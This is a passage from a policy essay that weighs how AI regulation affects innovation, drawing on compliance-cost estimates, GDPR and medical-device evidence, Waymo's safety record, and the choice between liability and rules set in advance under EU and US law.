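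A rule can also delay a product that would have prevented harm. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* made this argument against the 2024 act, predicting slower decisions on housing, jobs and government services for the people the act was meant to protect. The strength of the argument depends on how well the product works. It is weak for a hiring tool that nobody has compared with a recruiter, and much stronger for driverless cars, whose crashes people can count.

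Apart from the cost of compliance, uncertainty about a rule can lead a firm to postpone an investment that is worth making. Suppose a start-up is considering a study planner for schools and cannot tell whether the EU will class it as high-risk. The start-up would make €400,000 if the planner is not high-risk and lose €200,000 if it is. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the project earns €100,000 on average. But if official guidance will settle the question in a year, and waiting would reduce the profit by €50,000, the start-up should wait. It would then go ahead only if the planner is not high-risk, so it would have an even chance of earning €350,000 and no chance of a loss, which is worth €175,000 on average. A clear rule would end the wait even if it were strict.

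In a panel of small and medium-sized European firms, 30% named uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, compared with 12% that named limited resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

Finally, regulation can slow innovation by protecting incumbents. A large supplier can afford to comply, and a cautious customer may prefer a supplier with an established compliance department. If challengers stay out of the market, the large supplier has less reason to improve its product or lower its price, which hurts its customers as well as the small firms that gave up.

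### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the best current example of a product whose delay would probably cost lives. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If people would otherwise have driven the same passengers the same distance, a rule that kept the cars off the road until they were perfect would have led to more than five times as many injury crashes on those trips.

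The figures are Waymo's own. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars that produced the record may differ from those on the road today. Even so, the gap could shrink a good deal and the robotaxis would still have the better record.

California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause freeway rides, make changes and resume gradually from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no collisions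 or injuries.

Both sides can be right, because an average over 270 million miles is little guide to the danger to a road crew working behind traffic cones. A regulator who waited for that danger to appear in crash statistics could act only after a worker was hurt. The department had also given Waymo a chance to fix the fault, and the fix had not worked. The order was narrow, since Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and can return to freeways once it shows that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

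The order also has a downside, because some of those freeway passengers will now travel with human drivers. The downside would be much greater if regulators adopted the standard Reimer thinks the public will demand, that robotaxis be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. Under that standard, robotaxis that halved injuries could not expand.

### How rules can help innovation

A hospital usually cannot tell an accurate diagnostic tool from an inaccurate one before buying it. If it distrusts all of them, good developers lose sales along with bad ones. An official test lets good developers show that their tools are accurate. *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* argues that the EU AI Act could strengthen European health care in this way, by attesting to the safety and quality of its products.

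Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a blocked artery open, provide some evidence that regulation slows beneficial innovation. American regulators required more testing before sale than European regulators. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, 2020) compared the two markets. The extra testing delayed new stents but showed doctors which ones worked, and Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have gained from requiring more of it. The finding applies best to AI products that, like stents, do one measurable job.

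Rules can also redirect research. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict but well-designed environmental rules push companies to invent cleaner and sometimes cheaper processes. The weak version of this *Porter hypothesis* is that regulation stimulates some innovation, and the strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. Reviews of the research have found good support for the weak version and mixed support for the strong one. For AI, the weak version would mean that a duty to look for bias leads vendors to invent better ways of removing it, such as the one Karvonen and Marks tested on résumés. The strong version would require vendors to profit from this, which is plausible only if employers are willing to pay for fairer tools.

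An old argument for regulation is that companies don't always bear the costs of the harm they cause. Suppose a search company could prevent €3 million of losses to people falsely accused in its AI summaries by spending €1 million a year to check the summaries against their sources. If the company doesn't bear those losses, it saves €1 million by not checking. A rule requiring the checks would raise its costs and perhaps delay its next feature, but would leave society €2 million better off. Lower spending on new features is therefore not always a loss to society, because the company may have funded some of that spending by leaving other people with losses they never agreed to bear.

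### When is it worth waiting?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. The technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive, but it may cause serious social damage, and people learn only gradually whether it will. If the damage occurs, some industries may be unable to return to their old methods. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as the damage comes to seem less likely.

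A simplified example shows why irreversibility matters. A technology brings benefits of €10 million a year for ten years. There is a one-in-five chance that it also does €40 million of harm a year. A year of use would reveal whether it does, but so would a small trial at no cost.

| Expected value over ten years | Introduce it everywhere now | Run a one-year trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Society can withdraw it | €74m | €72m |
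| Society cannot withdraw it | €20m | €72m |

In the first year of general use, the expected benefit is 10 − 0.2 × 40, or €2 million. If society can then withdraw the technology, it also has a four-in-five chance of nine more good years, worth 0.8 × 90, or €72 million. If it cannot, the expected benefit is €2 million a year for ten years, or €20 million. The trial gives up the first year's €2 million but keeps the €72 million. Compared with immediate release, it therefore loses €2 million if the technology can be withdrawn and gains €52 million if it cannot.

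In the model, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves. Faster growth raises the later stakes relative to the gains from adopting today, so it becomes more important to learn about the possible damage first. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too fast when they do not bear all the damage, and that one rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on the technology, combined with restrictions in particular sectors, could give the best results in the model.

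Gans (2024) replies that the conclusion depends on how society learns. In the table, a small trial reveals everything. But if the harm appears only when many people use the technology, society learns nothing by waiting, and a year's delay just loses a year of use. Gans finds that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals problems sooner, and that the case for it is stronger when adoption is reversible.

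Most harms from false and biased outputs are reversible for society, if not for the victim. An employer can switch off a hiring tool, and Google can remove a false summary, although neither step gives back a lost job or concert. This is a reason not to delay such products for long. But Gans's argument assumes that someone is checking for errors. Nobody was checking at the Dutch probation service, so it learned nothing from seven years of wrong scores. For tools like its OXREC formula, the two models together support early use with compulsory monitoring.

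### What happened after Europe's privacy law

AI laws are so new that most of the evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from older rules. The closest of these is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and they found that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They then modelled the app market with and without the law, and estimate that the GDPR lowers both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

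Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition. The GDPR reached the whole European market at once, so no similar group of apps was exempt, and other changes in the Play Store may explain part of the fall. They think the study probably overestimates the effect on exits. The estimate of consumer surplus also leaves out privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive as well as fewer, and the people whose data those apps stopped collecting presumably gained something.

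The result applies best to cheap consumer AI apps that depend on personal data. Many phone apps are free and earn their money from targeted advertising, so the GDPR cut their income as well as raising their costs. Vendors of hiring software charge employers, so a duty to test that software for bias does not threaten their source of revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture funding of technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that favours free enterprise, summarises the results as 17% to 26% fewer deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 34% to 40% less money raised per deal. This is the best evidence that a new rule can unsettle investors. But the study covers only the law's early period, when uncertainty was greatest, and some of the money may have arrived later.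 If investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts it twice, as a European loss and as an American gain. Funding is also only an indirect measure of whether companies make useful products.

There is also evidence that regulation can favor incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examined more than 27,000 websites' use of outside web technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. An AI law that made employers nervous about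 unfamiliar vendors could have a similar effect.

### French employers and medical devices

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used that threshold to study the effect on patents. Their data cover more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When their market grows, firms of that size also increase their innovation less than other firms do. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to 2.2% of consumption.

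The loss occurs only in incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. A firm with 48 employees has little reason to pursue an improvement that would let it hire four more people, because the new obligations would cancel the gain. The obligations hardly matter if an invention might take the firm to 500 employees. Aghion and colleagues therefore think radical innovation is probably unaffected.

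The 5.4% figure comes from labour rules and does not transfer to AI rules, but the mechanism may, since lawmakers often exempt small firms to spare them fixed costs. Colorado's 2024 act excused most employers with fewer than 50 staff from its costliest duties, and the EU has lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies. Each exemption makes it expensive for a firm to grow past the size limit. The Commission proposed extending some of the EU's privileges to somewhat larger companies, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

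Medical devices are closer to AI, because a regulator often has to judge something new. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind took 34% longer, or about seven extra months, to get through the American approval process than the next one of that kind. Technological novelty explained little of the difference. Approval was faster when the regulator had published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device. For AI, this suggests that vague criteria can do as much damage as strict ones, and that a regulator can reduce delay by publishing clear criteria.

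Gans cites a larger effect from Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The drop followed a threat of lawsuits rather than a duty to test, so the finding matters for critics of regulation who favour liability as the alternative. A patent count also does not show whether the missing implants would have been safe. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that publicity about accidents with CT scanners in 2009 led to more inventions that reduced radiation. The weak Porter hypothesis would predict this, although the pressure came from public alarm rather than a rule.

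### What AI laws cost, and who did the sums

Published estimates of the EU AI Act's cost to one company range from about €10,000 to €600,000, and most of the gap comes from one assumption.

The Commission estimates a theoretical maximum cost of around €10,000 for a company that makes a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The research institute CEPS, which carried out the underlying study with two partners, estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system consists of a company's written procedures for controlling design, testing and complaints. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) stresses that a company that already has such procedures would not bear the full cost.

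CEPS wrote that clarification in response to Mueller. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, he put the cost for a typical small or medium-sized user of a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS suspects he added its highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Tech Monitor quoted the objection that this would be a "truly exceptional case", and Mueller's reply that the figures came from the Commission's own assessment.

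A more serious problem with the €31 billion estimate is that, according to CEPS, it applies a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, although most of the duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS took to be a tenth of the total. A tenth of €31 billion over five years is about €620 million a year, not far above the Commission's range of €100 million to €500 million. But the proportion of high-risk systems is uncertain. In a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups described by Whittaker in *EU AI Act*, at least a third expected to be classed as high-risk. If they were right, the same calculation would give about €2 billion a year.

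In March 2026 Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, still put the initial costs for a 50-worker company making an AI tool for machinery or medical devices at €320,000 to €600,000 (*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, 2026). She also argues that such companies already work under the strictest product-safety rules in the world. That argument weakens her estimate, because a medical-device maker that follows those rules should already have most of the procedures whose cost she counts.

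The table sets out the main estimates for Europe and two American states, along with who produced or commissioned them.

| Estimate by | For | Figure | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Itself | €100–500m a year | 5–15% of AI is high-risk; technical standards exist |
| CEPS | European Commission | €193,000–330,000 per company, then €71,400 a year | The company starts with no quality system |
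| Mueller | Center for Data Innovation | €31bn over five years | All AI spending bears the full cost |
| Bonefeld-Dahl | DIGITALEUROPE | €320,000–600,000 per company | The company has to build most controls anew |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Itself | $835m in the first year | Draft rules on automated decisions |
| Common Sense Institute | Itself | $5.5bn of Colorado's output in 2030 | A fall in venture funding applies to the whole technology sector |

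Nobody has yet replaced these forecasts with measurements. The Commission conceded in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of the AI Act's costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It surveyed companies that had promised to comply early and received 44 responses. From these it estimated that costs would be 34% higher if the technical standards were not ready, which became one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The average among those who gave a figure was about 57%, but neither estimate is reliable with so few respondents.

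The App Association points out in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that postponing the deadline does not make compliance cheaper when the deadline arrives. That is largely right, though a company that has clear standards by then will waste less on lawyers. Consumer groups made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance at all.

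The California Privacy Protection Agency did a fuller calculation for its draft rules. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) expected the whole package to cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. Those rules would then cost $125 million to $250 million a year. The agency could estimate a dollar value for only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime. It also expected less discrimination but found no reliable way to value it, so the published totals cannot show whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost. The state's chamber of commerce paid for a rival report, which concluded that the agency had drastically underestimated the costs and overestimated the savings (summarised in CalChamber, 2025). The agency narrowed the rules before finalising them in September 2025 (Francis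 and Gluck, 2025).

The most quoted figure for Colorado is the least reliable. The Common Sense Institute took the 40% fall in money per deal from the study of venture funding after the GDPR, applied it to the growth of Colorado's venture funding, and estimated a loss of 764 jobs and $143 million of output in 2030. It then assumed that the state's whole technology sector would contribute 40% less to growth, which raised the loss to 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion. Nothing in the venture study supports that step, since most technology companies do not depend on venture deals. The institute added another 40,000 lost jobs by assuming that the act would raise costs in six industries by 1%. The Colorado Sun's opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) repeated the larger figures and cited a business group's report of a technology exodus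 from the state. The act never took effect, but some companies may well have left or stayed away in anticipation of it.

The cost of compliance looks small for developers of the largest models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated that complying with a draft of the Act would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the cost of building a general-purpose model. The estimate includes five full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. Because the staff cost is the same whatever the model cost to build, the share is lowest for the most expensive models, which is why critics warn that regulation favours incumbents.

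### Products that reached Europe late

Two AI products reached the EU late for reasons other than the AI Act. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, two months after most of the world, because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open parts of its system to rivals.

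A 2025 survey of more than 1,000 firms in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States suggests that delays are common among small companies too. Nearly 60% of European developers blamed regulation for delays in launching products, compared with 44% of American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). About a third of the Europeans had removed or downgraded features. The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, commissioned the survey. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the group's funding.

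The gap between 60% and 44% is more informative than either figure alone, because many American firms also blame regulation even though the United States has no federal AI statute. The gap still does not isolate the effect of the AI Act. The European sample includes British firms, which the Act governs only if they sell into the EU, and few of the Act's duties applied at the time.

The survey's estimate of money lost is much too high. The App Association calculated that a year's delay in getting the latest AI models costs a typical European firm $313,000 in savings. It multiplied the firm's operating costs of $1.75 million by four fractions: the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depends on the delayed models (50%) and the share that firms cannot recover in other ways (70%). The formula leaves out the size of the saving,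 which in effect assumes that AI saves a firm all of its operating costs. Including the survey's median saving of 8.9% reduces the estimated loss to about $28,000.

Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. Losing a useful AI product therefore does harm, but we can't tell from a short block that people could evade how much harm a long delay would do.

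The most direct research on the AI Act so far concerns health care. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared device approvals, patent filings and venture funding for AI health products before and after the EU announced the Act. Over six years of data, it found no sustained, statistically significant change, apart from a difference between the averages of EU and non-EU countries in one data set. Il Sole 24 Ore contrasts this result with a warning from a Northwestern University study that strict rules could drive European start-ups to move their research abroad. Unlike that prediction, the health care result is based on observed data, but it covers the Act's announcement, not its enforcement. Health care may also be a poor place to look for an effect, because its developers already faced heavy regulation.

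People in the industry report more trouble than those figures show. At a conference covered by RAPS (2025), Hovestadt, a medical device expert, said it was hard to get AI products to market and find investors for them. He wanted the EU to repeal the AI Act for medical technology, and thought existing medical device law already covered AI. Such testimony can reveal a problem before it appears in the statistics, but it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the AI Act and how much from the older device law.

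Comparing start-ups in Europe and America also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the EU's AI Act. American investment in AI boomed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, between the Act's proposal in 2021 and its adoption in 2024. In 2025, AI attracted 64.5% of all American venture investment by value, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the NVCA, which represents the venture-capital industry. Europe could have fallen behind during the boom even without a new law.

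### Fewer products, or fewer valuable ones

Most of this research counts things such as apps, deals or patents. A fall in the count matters only if some of the missing items would have been good, which depends largely on whether anyone can predict which ones will be good.

Suppose 1,000 new apps appear each year and ten become hits. If developers can predict their own success, a rule that halves the number of new apps removes mostly failures, and nearly all ten hits survive. If success is random, the rule removes about five of the hits. App success is close to random, which is why Janßen and colleagues could find a large loss to consumers even though many apps have hardly any users. In the French results, by contrast, the firms that gave up were pursuing small improvements. General-purpose AI may resemble the apps, because even its developers have often failed to predict what people would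 use it for. A résumé-ranking tool has a known purpose and customer, so regulating it is less likely to prevent an unexpected success.

Losing some products is also beneficial. If a vendor withdraws a hiring tool because it cannot show that the tool measures what the job requires, the market has one fewer product, but only the vendor is worse off.

Bonefeld-Dahl describes a harder case. A manufacturer's production line kept stopping at night because animals set off the light barriers that protect workers from the machines. The company developed an AI camera to distinguish people from other objects, but abandoned it after reviewing the AI Act's requirements, which included technical documentation, security tests and monitoring after installation. The factory lost a useful device. But if the camera mistook a crouching worker for an animal, the machine would keep running, so somebody should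 test such a product before anyone relies on it. Whether the Act did harm here depends on how much of the required work a careful engineer would have done anyway.

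## When does liability work better than rules set in advance?

The company that abandoned its AI camera had to plan for a list of duties before the camera had hurt anyone. If liability had been the only control, the company could have installed the camera, tested it as much as it chose and paid compensation if a machine injured a worker. Liability would have been better only if the prospect of paying had led the company to test the camera properly.

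The economist Steven Shavell devised the standard way of thinking about this choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He assumes that companies weigh the cost of a precaution against what it will save them, and asks whether liability or regulation brings them closer to the precautions that are worth their cost to society. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

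### Four tests on three harms

Liability works better when a company understands its risks better than an official does, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. This is usually the case with false accusations. Google can compare an AI summary with the pages it draws on, but no official could list in advance the names that a model will confuse. With medical answers, the developer knows what people ask and what the model replies, while pharmacists know the right doses and could write a single test for all developers. With a biased hiring tool, the employer and the vendor hold the records, but they may know no more than the regulator until somebody compares the tool's results across groups. They may also prefer not to check, because a test that reveals bias could help a plaintiff.

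Liability works poorly when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. A firm with $1 million can lose no more than that, so a possible $10 million judgment gives it no more reason to take care than a possible $1 million one. A large developer can afford to compensate a defamed business. A start-up that sells a health chatbot may be unable to pay compensation if the chatbot's advice leaves even one child with permanent liver damage. A hiring vendor may owe each applicant little but be unable to pay all of them if it makes the same mistake with thousands.

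Companies also take too little care if they expect to escape being sued. A business that loses orders because of a false accusation usually finds out why, but a private person harmed by one may not. A parent whose child falls ill after a chatbot recommends a double dose of paracetamol can connect the illness with the advice. A patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a lump may never learn that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Job applicants rejected by a biased system rarely know that they have a claim.

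Courts spend money only on harms that have led to a claim, while a rule imposes costs on every company it covers, including those with harmless products. Liability is much cheaper for damaging accusations, because an agency would have to supervise billions of answers to prevent a few of them. By contrast, testing a chatbot on several hundred dosing questions would probably cost less than one court trial with medical experts. The difference in cost is smaller for hiring tools. Many audits would examine tools that turn out to be fair, but lawsuits are also slow and expensive, as Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows.

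By these criteria, liability works better for false accusations against businesses, while rules set in advance work better for biased hiring tools. Medical answers need both rules that require testing on common questions with known answers and liability to compensate people for injuries nobody foresaw.

### The same precaution, with and without a likely lawsuit

Suppose an employer screens applicants with software, and a $150,000 audit would prevent 100 wrongful rejections. Each rejection costs the applicant $5,000, perhaps in wages lost before she finds another job. The audit would prevent $500,000 of harm, a net saving to society of $350,000.

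If all 100 applicants would otherwise sue and win, the employer would save $500,000 in damages by paying for the audit. But if only two would sue, it expects to save $10,000 and skips the audit.

Suppose an AI search company's summaries confuse a roofing firm with a convicted fraudster, and the firm loses $400,000 in cancelled contracts. As evidence, the firm has a copy of the summary, letters from the customers and its own accounts. The search company could have prevented the error by spending $150,000 to check its summaries against their sources. If the roofing firm has an 80% chance of winning full compensation, the check saves the search company an expected $320,000 in compensation.

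| | Hiring audit | Check on AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Harm it prevents | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Share of the harm the company expects to pay for | 2% | 80% |
| Damages it expects to save | $10,000 | $320,000 |
| What it does under liability alone | Skips the audit | Pays for the check |

Liability also leaves the search company free to find a cheaper method. If a $40,000 filter on accusations of crime would catch the same error, the company will choose the filter, whereas a rule prescribing the full check would waste $110,000. But if the roofer's chance of winning falls below 37.5%, the company saves money by skipping the full check. American courts have not settled how far disclaimers or Section 230 protect AI companies, so the company's lawyers might well advise that the chance is below 37.5%.

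Changes to the law on lawsuits could also give the employer a financial reason to pay for the hiring audit. It would have one if at least 30 of the 100 applicants sued successfully. If only two did, each would have to win $75,000, or 15 times their loss, to justify the audit. A legislature could set the right multiple only if it knew how many victims never sue. A group action is more practical. If one lawsuit covered all 100 applicants and had a better than 30% chance of success, the audit would pay for itself. Workday's dispute over whether applicants may sue together therefore matters more for vendors' incentives than any one applicant's claim.

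### Using both

A rule set in advance can require a precaution even where it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the audit also costs $150,000 at a small employer but prevents only ten wrongful rejections there, worth $50,000 in total. A law that required every employer to run one would produce a net gain of $350,000 at each large employer and a net loss of $100,000 at each small one. If small employers outnumbered large ones by more than three and a half to one, the law would do more harm than good.

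Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyses the case where the regulator does not know how much risk each company poses and some companies escape suit or cannot pay damages. Either regulation or liability can work better in that case, but using both is generally best. The regulator should then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of damages will push the riskiest companies to do more than the standard requires. For hiring, that could mean requiring every employer to do a cheap calculation of its selection rates, and relying on the threat of a lawsuit to make those with bad figures investigate further.

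### Europe's liability for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays for it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

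A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A court considers how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, which group it was meant for and whether it can keep learning after sale. As long as the company controls the software, it remains responsible for defects in its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A later, better model does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

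Warnings protect developers less under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) than they did in the Georgia defamation case. According to the directive's preamble, a company cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by attaching a warning, because the test is what the public at large may expect. The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model invented a fact would struggle to prove this, since researchers have documented for years that models invent facts.

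Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends ten times too much, and the user ends up in hospital. If she sues the company, she first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the app's recommendation and her medical records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if the injury is typical of such a defect.

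If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Under the preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she typed in the wrong blood-sugar reading.

One of the presumptions links liability to rules set in advance by treating a breach of a safety requirement as evidence for the victim. By postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, the EU has therefore also postponed some of the help they would have given claimants.

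The directive less clearly covers bad advice from a general chatbot. Its preamble says that "information" is not a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer would cite that case, and might also cite the American ruling on the mushroom book. The injured user could give the same reply as to the mushroom ruling, and add that the preamble says software can cause damage "through its execution". The user's argument seems the better fit for a product that composes a new answer each time, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

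The directive compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. It does not list damage to reputation, and according to its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The roofing firm would get nothing under the directive, both because it is a company and because its loss is financial. The directive would not compensate a job applicant rejected by biased software either. Both would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

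Each member state also has to write the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"; Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill to do this on 4 December, five days before the start date. Until a state has passed its law, a victim there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company. Januschewsky, who builds software alone and was about to release an app, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms like his.

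### The directive that Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have covered some of the losses that the Product Liability Directive omits. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives job applicants who suffer discrimination by AI as an example of people the directive would have helped.

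The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and confirmed the decision that July (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that member states would have applied the rules differently. Some suspected American pressure, because the announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says some influence is possible but notes that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before the summit.

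The directive would have given the employer in the example little more reason to pay for the hiring audit. It would have made a claim easier to win for an applicant who already suspected the software, but the others still would not have known that they had a claim. Even if it had raised the share of successful claimants from 2% to 10%, the employer would have expected the audit to save $50,000, a third of its cost.

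The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives the roofer and the job applicant no right to compensation. The charger is a weak comparison too, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software that causes physical harm much like an exploding charger. Europe lacks a common rule for harm to reputations, careers and bank balances.

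### American proposals

American bills differ on whether to make AI developers easier or harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish specified information about the tools. The case for Lummis's approach is strongest when the professional can check the output, as a lawyer can by looking up a citation, and weaker when the tool reads a scan better than the doctor.

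By autumn 2026 most of the attention had moved to AI agents that break into computer systems. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that supporters argue the bill would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are people who are not bound by AI companies' terms of use, like the roofer and the job applicant. But Trahan's draft mainly covers harm done by agents, so it may not help either of them.

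The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The phrase comes from liability law, but the duty works as a rule set in advance because an official can check compliance before anyone is harmed. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

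### Will insurers cover it?

Insurance can cover damages that a small firm couldn't pay its victims itself, and insurers that charge careless firms more give those firms a reason to improve. Until recently, many general business policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI.

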